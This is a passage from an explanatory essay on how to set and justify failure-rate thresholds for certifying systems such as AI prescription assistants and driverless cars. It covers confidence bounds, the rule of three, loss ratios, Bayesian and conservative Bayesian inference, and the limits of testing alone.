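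The names of these two rates can mislead anyone who borrows the method for safety. The 1.5% is the *acceptable quality level*, which *Attribute Sampling Plans* defines as the agreed maximum share of faulty items in a batch. It mainly protects the producer, whose batches at that level will nearly always pass, even though the name sounds like a guarantee to the buyer. The buyer is protected by the *rejectable quality level* of 10%, at which batches rarely pass. In a safety certification, the tolerated failure rate p0 has to be used as the rejectable level, so that a system at p0 rarely passes. If a regulator set the acceptable level to 1% instead, the plan would nearly always pass a system that fails 1% of the time.

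Certifying a situation also has higher stakes than accepting a batch. A factory inspector samples each batch, so one bad decision lets one bad batch through, but a certification covers every later case of the same kind, possibly for years. Reliability demonstration testing, where engineers test some units to support a claim about a product, is a closer match. ASTM's *E3291-21* (2021) describes plans for this kind of testing by the same four choices that a certification rule involves.

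### What 95% confidence means

The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct bound over many uses. If many evaluators test systems with the same true failure rate and each calculates an upper bound, at least 95% of their bounds will be at or above the true rate, which Decision Science News illustrates with a simulation. The other bounds will be too low, and the evaluators who got them will have no way of telling.

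The chance that a system with a 95% bound of 1% has a failure rate below 1% depends on how many of the systems tested are safe, so it need not be 95%. Suppose a company puts 100 systems through the 299-trial plan, and ninety have a failure rate just over 1% while ten have a rate of 0.1%. Between four and five of the bad systems pass, as do about seven of the good ones, so nearly four in ten certifications are false. If the proportions were reversed, the same plan with the same 95% confidence would give fewer than one false certification in a hundred. Bayesian methods can give the chance that a particular system is safe, but they need evidence from outside the test record.

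In *Probabilistic Parameter Estimates that Require Less Small Print*, Hanley (2026) writes that people commonly misread confidence intervals despite warnings, and advises teachers to ask which true values might have produced the data. That question is useful for interpreting a record of 299 trials without a failure. A failure rate of 0.1% would produce such a record 74% of the time, a rate of 0.5% would produce it 22% of the time, and a rate of 1% only 5% of the time. Eddings similarly suggests comparing each rate with the one that fits the record best. For a record with no failures, the best fit is zero, and the 95% bound is the rate at which the record would be one-twentieth as likely as at a rate of zero.

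After n trials without a failure, the rule of three gives 3/n as an upper bound on the failure rate. People also misuse it to predict at most three failures in the next n trials. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) point out in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* that the bound applies to the average number of failures, and the actual number can be higher. If the true rate were exactly 3/n, the next n trials would bring four or more failures about 35% of the time.

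The confidence in "at most three" is therefore below 95%. Tuyl and colleagues put it between 87.5% and 93.75%. If four failures occur in 2n trials, each is equally likely to fall in either half, so the chance that all four fall in the second half is 1 in 16, or 6.25%. Subtracting that from 100% gives the higher figure. With five failures the chance is 1 in 32, about 3%, which is why Tuyl and colleagues suggest a "rule of four" for predicting the number of failures in a second series of the same length.

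### Objections to the rule

Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, complain that the rule of three works only for records with no failures, so it is awkward for comparing a new procedure that has had none with an old one that has had a few. This is true of the formula 3/n, but the Clopper-Pearson bound handles any number of failures, and the multipliers for zero to three failures (3.00, 4.74, 6.30, 7.75) cover most cases where someone would want a quick answer.

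A related but more serious objection is that some analysts calculate the bound only when nothing has failed, as Quigley and Revie (2011) observe in *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events*. The bound then depends only on n, so it is known before the test begins. Suppose a system's true failure rate is 2%. It will occasionally get through 299 trials without a failure, and whenever it does, the bound of 1% will be wrong. The method achieves its 95% confidence level only because the same system usually does fail and then gets a higher bound. If a developer publishes only the clean results, readers see only the misleading bounds. The remedy is to commit before the test to publishing the bound however many failures occur.

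Quigley and colleagues also object that combining several bounds compounds their pessimism. Suppose a process has ten separate steps and fails if any step fails. An evaluator tests each step 300 times and sees no failures, which gives a bound of 1% per step, or 10% for the process if the bounds are added. But if the true failure rates of the steps added up to 10%, the chance of seeing no failures in all 3,000 trials would be about one in ten trillion. The objection is right about adding bounds, but the evaluator can avoid the problem by calculating one bound for the whole process. Ten clean records would have a one-in-twenty chance if the combined failure rate were about 1%, so the bound for the process is about 1%, the same as for a single step.

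When n cases produce no failures, Quigley and colleagues propose 2/(5n) as a best estimate of the failure rate, which they prefer to a worst-case bound. In one example, a national audit finds that 1 in 100 sepsis deaths was preventable. A hospital changes how it manages these patients and then has no preventable deaths among 50. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 6%, while their formula gives an estimate of 0.8%, which they interpret as a reduction in risk. But a hospital with an unchanged risk of 1% would have no preventable deaths among 50 patients about 60% of the time, so the result is very weak evidence of a change. The estimate might be useful for ranking options when someone must choose immediately. As an upper bound, 0.4/n would have only about 33% confidence, which is far too low for certification.

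After n trials without a failure, some analysts avoid an estimate of zero by assuming that the next trial will fail, which gives 1/(n + 1). Breitung and Maes object that this is almost the same as the estimate after one real failure, 1/n. A company that used it would spend nearly as much on parts that had never failed as on parts that had. Upper bounds differ more clearly, at 3.00/n for no failures and 4.74/n for one.

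Winkler and colleagues warn that a high estimate of a failure rate is not always the cautious one. The newborn daughter of one of them, Smith, tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, the first positive result after about 13,000 correct negatives in an experimental screening programme. The chance that she had the disorder depended on how often the test gives false positives. Using the rule-of-three bound of 3/13,000 for that rate gave a chance of less than 2%, while a best estimate that also used expert knowledge of the test gave about 5%. The "conservative" bound made the danger look smaller because a positive result is less likely to be correct when false positives are more common.

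The same can happen when a regulator compares an AI assistant with the physicians it would replace. Using an upper bound on the assistant's failure rate is cautious, but using an upper bound on the physicians' rate makes the assistant look better.

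## How should the cost of a wrong approval set the bar?

With a confidence bound, a regulator can say which failure rates a record rules out. Someone still has to decide how low the failure rate must be, and how sure the regulator must be that it is that low. The first decision depends on how the benefit of each use compares with the harm of each failure, and the second on how the harm of a false certification compares with that of a needless delay.

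### The failure rate at which approval stops paying

Suppose each use of a system brings a benefit B and each failure costs C, in the same unit. Over n uses the benefit is nB and the expected cost is npC, so approval pays when

p < B/C

This makes B/C a natural choice for the tolerated failure rate, p0. The number of uses cancels out.

Suppose, using invented figures, that ending the physician's review of the prescription assistant's renewals saves $20 per renewal, and that a bad renewal costs $40,000 on average in hospital treatment and compensation. B/C is then 1 in 2,000, or 0.05%. At a failure rate of 0.1%, every 1,000 renewals would save $20,000 and cost $40,000.

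B and C can also be measured in injuries. Suppose faster renewals prevent four strokes per 100,000 renewals, because fewer patients run out of tablets, and one bad renewal in 50 causes an injury as serious as a stroke. Then B is 0.00004 injuries and C is 0.02, so the tolerated failure rate is 0.2%, or one in 500. Combining the two calculations would require putting a price on a stroke, which is the source of most problems with this method.

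Only the failures that approval adds should count against it. If 0.03% of renewals are bad even when a physician reviews every one, then on the money figures the assistant working alone could fail on up to 0.08% of them and approval would still save money.

### How sure the regulator must be

Let u be the probability, given the record, that the true failure rate exceeds p0. Count a needless delay as a cost of 1, so that a false certification costs L. Approving then has an expected cost of uL, and withholding approval has an expected cost of 1 − u. Approving is the cheaper option when uL ≤ 1 − u, which rearranges to

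u ≤ 1/(1 + L)

*Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) derives this rule for factories deciding whether a production process is good enough. If wrongly certifying a situation is as bad as wrongly refusing to, the regulator can accept up to a 50% chance that the situation is unsafe. The limit falls to 10% if wrongly certifying is nine times as bad, and to just under 1% if it is a hundred times as bad.

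A robot can make the same comparison whenever it decides whether to act or defer. In *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026), raising the cost of an error from half to twenty times the cost of deferring lowered the best cut-off for acting from 1.0, where the robot acts on every prediction, to 0.236, where it defers often. The calculation assumes that deferring never causes a failure, which is optimistic if the robot defers to someone who may also make mistakes, such as a tired physician.

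The loss ratio depends partly on how quickly the regulator would notice a mistake. Suppose Utah approved an assistant that fails 1% of the time, and physicians kept reviewing a random 5% of renewals. On average, they would see their first failure after about 2,000 renewals. If they recognised it and the state withdrew its approval at once, the false certification would have caused about 20 bad renewals. Without sampling, it could cause 10,000 over a million renewals. Good monitoring after approval therefore lowers L, so less evidence is needed beforehand.

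### From a loss ratio to a number of trials

To apply the rule, a regulator needs a way to get from a test record to u. Kaur does this with odds. The *prior odds*, O₀, are the probability that the situation is unsafe divided by the probability that it is safe, before the test. The *likelihood ratio*, Λ, is the probability of the observed record if the situation is unsafe, divided by its probability if the situation is safe. Multiplying the two gives the odds after the test. Since u ≤ 1/(1 + L) is the same condition as odds of at most 1/L, the regulator should approve when

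O₀ × Λ ≤ 1/L

In Kaur's worked case, an unsafe model causes harm in 1% of trials and a safe one in 0.5%. Kaur uses this ratio because safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction. After n trials without harm, Λ is (0.99/0.995)ⁿ, so each clean trial lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by about half a percent. If L is 100 and the prior odds are even, Λ has to fall to 0.01, which takes 915 clean trials. If the unsafe model's harm rate is 0.1% and the safe model's is again half that, it takes 9,204 trials, and at 0.01% it takes 92,097. Kaur considers 915 trials well within reach of current practice and 92,097 out of reach.

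If the regulator has good reason to start from odds of 1 to 9, meaning a 10% chance that the situation is unsafe, Λ only has to fall to 0.09, and 478 clean trials are enough. The same formula gives the other entries in this table for the 1% case:

| Loss ratio L | Highest acceptable chance that the situation is unsafe | Clean trials from even odds | Clean trials from odds of 1 to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
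| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 458 | 21 |
| 100 | 0.99% | 915 | 478 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,372 | 936 |

Making L ten times larger adds only about 457 trials, while cutting the failure rate tenfold multiplies the number of trials by ten. So a regulator with limited time for argument should spend most of it on the failure rate.

Because the 915-trial plan allows no failures, a system with a failure rate of 0.5%, which counts as safe here, would pass only about 1% of the time. A regulator can allow some failures, but each one doubles the odds that the system is unsafe and takes about 139 more trials to offset. A system that fails exactly 0.5% of the time would meet the bar after roughly 3,000 trials with 15 failures.

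### Why 95%?

These calculations don't produce the familiar figure of 95%. After 299 clean trials, the evaluator can rule out a failure rate of 1% at 95% confidence. In Kaur's set-up, the same record has a likelihood ratio of 0.22. Starting from even odds, that leaves an 18% chance that the system is unsafe, so approval is justified only if a false certification is at most about 4.5 times as bad as a delay. Starting from odds of 1 to 9 that the system is unsafe, approval is justified if a false certification is up to about 40 times as bad.

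Jiang and Yang arrive at a different loss ratio, 19, for a 95% rule in manufacturing. Factories measure how comfortably a process stays within its specification, often on samples of 20 to 50 items. Many approve any process whose estimated score reaches the target, which treats wrong approvals and wrong rejections as equally bad and approves a process exactly at the target about half the time. A stricter factory requires the lower 95% confidence bound to reach the target. This is the best rule for a loss ratio of 19 if there is no prior information and the estimate is roughly normal. So a 95% rule can correspond to a loss ratio of 4.5, 19 or 40, depending on the prior odds and on which failure rates the regulator is comparing.

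Drug regulation has the best-studied example of such a convention. A clinical trial normally allows a 2.5% chance of approving an ineffective drug. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, trace this standard to manufacturing and call such levels arbitrary. They used data on the burden of each disease to estimate the health cost of both errors, then calculated the error rate and trial size that would minimise the expected cost:

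| Disease | Cost-minimising chance of approving an ineffective drug |
|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 8.1% |
| Prostate cancer | 1.2% |

Patients with advanced pancreatic cancer lose little if a drug doesn't work and a lot if they miss one that does. These percentages are error rates for a trial, so they can't be used directly as values of u, and different estimates of the harms would change them. But the percentages differ by a factor of more than 20, so no single convention could suit all four diseases.

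The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has begun to loosen the convention. Its draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), would let a company define success as a high enough probability that the drug's effect exceeds a clinically meaningful size. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, notes that companies may still set the required probability to reproduce the old error rates. Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek, in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, write that companies using substantial prior information may instead base success on a comparison of risks and benefits, though the guidance gives less concrete advice on how to do this.

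Research on AI and robots often keeps the old numbers but justifies them differently. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) gives a rule that approves a controller when the probability that it is reliable enough reaches 95%. This implies an L of 19, but the paper leaves the cost of wrongly rejecting a controller to later work. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that studies of whether AI helps people cause harm should invert the usual priorities, because missing a danger is worse than a false alarm. They recommend at least a 95% chance of detecting a worrying effect, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. At that minimum, the chance of missing the effect is also 5%, which is stricter than usual but doesn't give avoiding misses priority over avoiding false alarms.

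### Upper bounds in a cost calculation

The rule u ≤ 1/(1 + L) treats all unsafe systems as equally bad, but a system just over the tolerated rate does barely more harm than one just under it, while a system at ten times the rate does about ten times as much. If harm is proportional to the number of failures, a regulator can stop using a cut-off between safe and unsafe and approve when the probability-weighted average of p is below B/C.

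Winkler and colleagues warn against using the upper confidence bound in that comparison as a precaution. In their contrast agent example, the upper bound was twelve times the old agent's rate. When they combined the clean record of 167 patients with a prior estimate centred on the old agent's rate, the average was 0.022%, about a seventh of the old rate. The lower figure relies heavily on the prior, so it is open to dispute. But a regulator who treats the upper bound as the expected rate will reject almost anything with a short record.

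An upper bound can also make a system look safer than it is. Suppose there is a 96% chance that a system fails once in 10,000 uses, and a 4% chance that it has a fault the tests can't trigger, which would make it fail once in ten. The regulator can be 95% sure that the failure rate is no higher than 0.01%. But the average rate across the two possibilities is 0.41%, about forty times higher, and nearly all the expected harm comes from the 4% chance of a hidden fault.

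### When another trial is worth its cost

A regulator who isn't sure enough to approve can usually ask for more trials. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) sets out the general rule for AI agents deciding whether to rely on a stored memory or check it first. The agent runs a check only if the cost of the check plus the expected loss after it is lower than the expected loss from deciding now.

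Suppose a false certification would cost $10 million and a needless delay $100,000, so L is 100. The regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that the system's failure rate is 1% and a 90% chance that it is 0.01%. The expected loss is $1 million from approving now and $90,000 from withholding approval, so without a test the regulator should withhold.

Now suppose the regulator can run 500 trials at $30 each and will approve only if none fails. The bad system passes 0.66% of the time, which adds $6,570 to the expected loss, and the good system fails 4.9% of the time, which adds $4,390. The test therefore costs $15,000 and cuts the expected loss by about $79,000, from $90,000 to about $11,000. Another 500 trials would cost a further $15,000 but save only about $10,000 more, even with the best pass mark for the longer test, so a regulator choosing between 500 and 1,000 trials should stop at 500.

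A test is useless if it is too short to change the decision. In this example, even a clean record over fewer than about 240 trials wouldn't bring the odds down to 1 in 100, so the regulator would withhold approval whatever the outcome.

Exposure matters here even though it cancels out of B/C. If the system handled ten times as many cases, both losses would be about ten times larger, and the second 500 trials would save about $100,000. Montazerhodjat and Lo make the same argument for medicine, where a drug for 100,000 patients needs a larger trial than a drug for 10,000.

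### Costs that nobody can price

The loss ratio can be useful even as a rough estimate, though regulators may object that nobody can put a credible price on a catastrophe. In Kaur's 1% case, raising L from 100 to 1,000 increases the number of trials required by only about half. An analyst can also publish results for a range of ratios and let readers choose. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) does this with seven cost ratios, from 0.1 to 9, for a system that helps decide which donated kidneys should leave the normal order of allocation. Refusing to name a ratio doesn't avoid the problem, because an approval standard already implies certain costs, and Montazerhodjat and Lo show how to derive them.

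This objection applies much more strongly to the tolerated failure rate. If C is ten times the estimate, B/C is ten times too high, and so is the failure rate the regulator accepts. A few very expensive failures can cause this mistake. Suppose 999 failures in 1,000 cost $1,000 each and the other costs $100 million. The average is about $101,000, but a record of 20 failures has a 98% chance of containing only $1,000 failures, and an estimate based on those would be about a hundred times too low. With some heavy-tailed distributions, the average is infinite and B/C is zero.

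Such cases need more than a single average. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* adds a limit on the probability of a large loss, and the agent may not proceed if the probability exceeds that limit, however good the average is. A regulator can also narrow the situation being certified. Utah, for example, could end the reviews for melatonin and keep them for blood thinners. Both measures still require evidence about rare disasters, and a few hundred trials provide very little of it.

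### Who bears the harm

B/C adds up benefits and harms regardless of who gets them. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) describes a patent for an automated car that keeps further from a large truck and closer to a small car, because hitting the small car would probably do less damage. The total harm falls, but over millions of miles the drivers of small cars can expect slightly more crashes than truck drivers.

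Koopman's *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* takes this much further by imagining that driverless cars cut US road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that everyone killed is a child on a marked crossing, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. Koopman doubts that the public would accept this, and argues that no choice of weights would fix a rule based on a single total. Koopman instead proposes separate limits, including one against any substantial increase in risk to an identifiable group of road users. A system must meet every limit, but doesn't have to be perfect on any of them.

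Much of this fits within the B/C rule if the regulator applies the rule to each group separately. For pedestrians who get no benefit from robotaxis, B is zero, so any added risk is unacceptable under the rule. This requires more testing, because each group needs its own record, and children on crossings appear in only a small share of the miles. Someone also has to decide how large an increase in risk is substantial, which raises the question of who may set tolerable risk.

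### The victims of delay

Delay can kill people too. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an opinion piece about the FDA, argues that newspapers write about the people a bad drug kills, while those who die waiting for a good one lie in an "invisible graveyard". If that is right, a regulator will feel a higher loss ratio than the public does and ask for too much evidence. Stating L openly at least lets others challenge it.

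The best-known attempt to count the deaths caused by delay is a model of driverless cars by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American policy research organisation. Their report, *The Enemy of Good*, uses 500 scenarios to compare allowing the cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are nearly perfect. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) details two of them. If the cars went on sale in 2020 at 10% safer and improved to 90% safer by 2035, they would save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. If they went on sale in 2040, already nearly perfect, they would save 580,000. The difference averages 26,000 lives for each of the twenty years of delay. In the long run, early introduction saved more lives in all 500 scenarios.

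Part of the gain comes from an assumption that the cars improve faster when more of them are on the road. That is plausible for software that learns from driving, but it wouldn't hold for a system that stays the same after approval. Kalra also warned that a backlash after one bad crash could halt the industry and cost more lives than waiting, and thought the right answer was probably somewhere between the two policies. (RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse co-founded a driverless-vehicle company, and states that this had no influence on the work.)

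The model is a strong argument against setting the tolerated failure rate close to zero. It has much less bearing on how sure a regulator should be, because the cars' safety at launch is an input to the model. According to RAND, how to tell whether a particular car has reached the threshold is a "critical unknown." If a regulator approves a car it believes is 10% safer and the car is actually 10% more dangerous, more people die in the early years, and the case for approval depends entirely on how fast the car improves.

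## What can prior evidence add to a record without failures?

Kaur's odds compare one safe failure rate with one unsafe rate. A real system could have any failure rate, and an assessor usually knows something about the system before the first trial, such as how its developers built it or how earlier versions behaved. In Bayesian statistics, the assessor expresses this knowledge as a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible values of the failure rate p. After a clean record of n trials, the assessor multiplies the prior probability of each value by (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of that record if the value is correct, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This moves nearly all the probability of high failure rates to low ones.

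The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n clean trials, it gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that the next trial fails, and a chance of (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) that the next m trials are all clean. If none of the 250 patients in Utah's first phase had a failure, the chance of a failure with the next patient would be 1 in 252, or 0.4%. The chance that the next 250 patients would also have none would be 251/501, or just over 50%. The prior's 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/(n + 1), almost the same as the rule of three, so it isn't unusually pessimistic.

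### The limits of testing alone

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, applied this reasoning to software that can crash an aircraft. The usual requirement was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. This is not excessive, since even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. With a flat prior on the hourly failure rate, they found that software that has run for t hours without failing has an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. An even chance of running for a billion hours without a failure therefore requires a billion hours of testing without one, or about 114,000 years.

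A stronger prior shortens the test, but then most of the confidence comes from the prior. In one of their examples, engineers want a 50% chance that a system will run for a million hours, but can test it for only a thousand. One prior that lets them reach this target already puts the chance at 46% before the test, so the test adds only four percentage points.

Butler and Finelli, two NASA engineers, reached the same conclusion in the same year without using priors. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, they calculated how long testers would wait, on average, for a single failure if the software failed on one 10-hour flight in a billion. The wait is more than a million years with one copy running and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Fixing bugs along the way doesn't help enough. Extrapolating from the bug records of six programs, they estimated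 that finding just the last bug testers needed to remove would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

These figures assume that the software handles about ten inputs a second and is tested no faster than it runs in use. For a system that gets one input a month and can be tested on an input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli put the test time at 16 days. Some AI systems that make occasional decisions are closer to this case, provided someone can check the answers that quickly. Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the test equipment and the reference used to judge the results can be trusted.

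### Priors meant to be neutral

An assessor who wants to avoid putting opinions into the calculation might look for a neutral prior. Statisticians have several, and with plenty of data the choice hardly matters. With no failures it matters a lot, as the contrast agent given to 167 patients without a serious reaction shows:

| Prior | 95% upper bound | Chance that the next patient reacts | Chance that the next 167 have no reaction |
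|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.8% | 0.6% | 50% |
| Jeffreys | 1.1% | 0.3% | 71% |
| Extreme case | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The Jeffreys prior puts more probability near 0 and 1 than the uniform prior does. The most extreme prior of this kind is meant to let the data alone determine the estimate, but after a single trial without failure it gives an estimated failure rate of zero.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) reports that published calculations of how far driverless cars must be tested use both the flat prior and the Jeffreys prior. For a record without failures, switching from the flat to the Jeffreys prior cuts the required mileage by about 36%, even though the switch adds no evidence about the car.

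Winkler and colleagues conclude that no such prior is uninformative here. All of them put half their probability on failure rates above 50%, which nobody would believe of a contrast agent. They prefer a prior based on actual knowledge. Their hypothetical assessor expects the new agent to match the old one's failure rate of 0.15% on average, and is 95% sure that the rate is below 0.75%. They fit a smooth curve to these two judgements, and after the 167 patients the upper bound is 0.11%. They also tried weaker and stronger priors with the same average, and the bound never exceeded 0.4%.

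They are right that using some knowledge is better than pretending to have none. But their curve includes more than the two judgements. Before anyone receives the new agent, the curve already implies an 89% chance that the new agent is safer than the old one, and the clean record raises this to 96%. An assessor could easily accept both judgements without believing that the new agent was probably safer, and would not notice that using the curve added this assumption.

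### Conservative Bayesian inference

*Conservative Bayesian inference* avoids this problem by not choosing a curve. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) developed the approach for expert claims about software. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as "I am 90% confident that p is at most 0.0001". Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the assessor uses the one that leaves the least confidence in the system after the test.

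Suppose the tolerated failure rate is 0.001, the system has had 1,000 trials without a failure, and we were 90% confident beforehand that its failure rate was at most 0.0001. The least favourable prior that fits this belief puts the whole 90% at exactly 0.0001, because lower rates would make a clean record more likely and so strengthen the case for the system. It puts the remaining 10% just above 0.001, because a lower rate would count as safe and a much higher one would probably have caused a failure during the trials.

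With only two possible failure rates left, the update is simple. Writing θ for the prior confidence and ε for the rate it refers to:

confidence that p ≤ p0 = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p0)ⁿ]

A system that fails at a rate of 0.0001 gets through 1,000 trials without a failure 90.5% of the time, and one that fails at a rate of 0.001 does so 36.8% of the time. With prior probabilities of 0.9 for the lower rate and 0.1 for the higher, the probability of the lower rate after 1,000 trials without a failure is (0.9 × 0.905) / (0.9 × 0.905 + 0.1 × 0.368) = 0.814 / 0.851, or 96%. The trials alone would give an ordinary confidence of 63% that p is below 0.001. The 96% probability would justify approval if a false certification were up to about 22 times as bad as a needless delay.

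The answer depends heavily on the starting belief:

| Prior confidence that p ≤ 0.0001 | Confidence that p ≤ 0.001 after 1,000 clean trials | Clean trials needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 71% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 91% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 96% | 830 |

The ordinary calculation takes 2,995 clean trials, so a sceptical assessor needs more testing than someone who ignores prior evidence altogether.

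The gap between 0.0001 and 0.001 matters as much as the 90%. If the assessor were 90% confident only that p is at most 0.001, no clean record, however long, would raise that confidence. The least favourable prior would put the safe systems at 0.001 and the unsafe ones just above it, too close for any test to tell them apart. For the same reason, a prior belief that p is at most 0.0001 can never support a claim that the failure rate is lower than 0.0001.

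### Driverless cars, before and after a death

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to fatal crashes. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles, and the imagined company aimed to be a hundred times safer. If the company was already 90% confident that it had succeeded, it needed 69 million miles without a death to claim, at 95% confidence, that its cars were at least as safe as human drivers. RAND's ordinary calculation required 275 million. With only 10% prior confidence, the company needed 476 million.

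After one death, showing a rate below 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles requires 1.15 billion miles with a uniform prior, and 3.88 billion with the conservative method even at 90% prior confidence. In a second example, with 43 deaths and a limit of 0.87 per 100 million miles, the two methods require 6.4 billion and 78.9 billion miles, respectively.

The requirement grows so much because a death changes which prior is least favourable. Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can do better than one death per 10¹⁵ miles, since a tyre or engine can always fail. After a death, the least favourable prior puts the 90% probability at that floor, where a death is almost impossible, so the death counts heavily against the car being one of the good ones.

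The same thing happens in the example with 1,000 trials. If one trial fails and the assessor can add only that p is at least one in a million, confidence that p is at most 0.001 falls from 96% to about 2%. That confidence would be 69% if the assessor could justify placing the 90% at 0.0001, and zero if there were no lower bound on p.

In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) defend a seemingly absurd result of zero for a system that passed 999 of 1,000 trials. They argue that the assessor's beliefs were too limited to rule out the bad explanation. To get a useful answer after a failure, the assessor needs evidence for at least one more belief, for instance that the system is very good but probably not perfect. The assessor should settle these beliefs and the definition of a failure before the trials begin.

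Salako and Muhammad also show how much more evidence is needed when only part of a prior is trusted. With a full uniform prior, software must handle 4,602 requests without failing to reach a 99% chance of handling the next 46 without failing. They then kept only the probability that the uniform prior gives to each of three ranges. Under the least favourable prior consistent with those probabilities, the software needed between 39,000 and 47,000 requests without failure.

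### Evidence from another city or season

Records often come from conditions different from those in which the system will be used. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city and is moving to another. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous, the old record counts in full and the car needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% confident, the car needs another 19 million miles without a death, and at 80% confidence, another 170 million.

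That last figure is more than the first city required, because the strong belief about the car's safety applied only there. A longer record in the first city can make matters worse, because if the car does extremely well there, the most likely explanation may be that the city is unusually easy, which is what the 20% doubt was about.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car tested in winter and then used in summer, with the same rates of 0.0001 and 0.001. Given 80% prior confidence in the car in each season, and 90% confidence that summer is no worse, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones, though this is still better than discarding the winter record.

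Researchers have begun to assess language models in a similar way. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a set of priors, weights each type of task by how often users bring it, and reports the range of resulting estimates. The method covers tasks that each start in a fresh session, but not agents whose later steps depend on earlier ones, because those outcomes are not independent.

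### Where 90% could come from

The calculation is sound only if the assessor can defend the 90%, and an obvious source of evidence is the developer's track record. Littlewood and Strigini treat each earlier product as a trial of the developer's methods. With a uniform prior, n successes out of n give a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next product succeeds. Reaching 90% takes eight earlier systems, all with failure rates of at most 0.0001. Showing that even one system meets that limit, at 95% confidence, would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. The new system must also resemble the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

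Zhao and colleagues are more hopeful about simple safety devices that don't depend on machine learning, such as one that brings a car to a safe stop. Engineers can verify these by conventional methods, and could estimate θ from the share of similarly verified systems that later proved free of faults. The prescription assistant might similarly have a fixed rule that blocks a renewal when the patient's record lists a drug that reacts badly with the one being renewed. Such a rule supports a strong prior only for the failures it can block, which don't include reactions with a drug the patient forgot to mention.

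Historical data for such estimates are scarce. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property of software turned out to be false. According to their 1993 paper, British nuclear guidance addressed this with a fixed limit: assessors could not assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, whatever the evidence.

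### When design and test evidence share a flaw

Combining a prior with a test record assumes that the test provides new information. If the 90% came from 1,000 clean simulated trials, updating on those trials again would count them twice. A less obvious problem arises when designers and testers share a mistaken idea of what counts as dangerous.

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims*, compare two lines of evidence to a system with a backup, which one would expect to be more reliable than either part alone, though both parts can fail together. In experiments, using separately written versions of a program improved reliability less than it would have if the versions had failed independently, partly because an input that is hard for one version tends to be hard for the other.

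Suppose half of the 10% doubt in the worked example concerns a shared blind spot that would make an unsafe system look clean in every trial. After 1,000 clean trials, confidence is 92% instead of 96%. It peaks at about 93% with more testing, then falls to 87% by 10,000 clean trials. Even a system that fails only once in 10,000 trials would probably have failed by then, so the blind spot is a more likely explanation for the clean record than before. No number of these trials can raise confidence to 95%. A smaller set of trials with a different reference could do more, for example if pharmacists with access to hospital records checked a few hundred of the assistant's renewals.

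### Does the method hide a judgement?

Some engineers reject such calculations for software. Littlewood and Strigini describe respected practitioners who consider probabilities for design faults a "dangerous temptation for self-delusion". A figure like 96% can look more objective than it is, because it combines a measured record with an opinion. The word "conservative" adds to the risk, because the method is conservative only about what the assessor left unstated, and if the stated 90% is too high, the 96% will be too high as well.

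Zhao and colleagues warn that the least favourable prior for one question gives answers that are too optimistic for another. In the worked example, after only 100 clean trials, the prior that minimises confidence in the 0.001 limit implies an average failure rate of 0.018%. The highest average consistent with the same 90% belief is 0.049%, because the worst case for the average includes systems that fail about once in 100 trials. A regulator who compares the average failure rate with B/C needs the higher figure.

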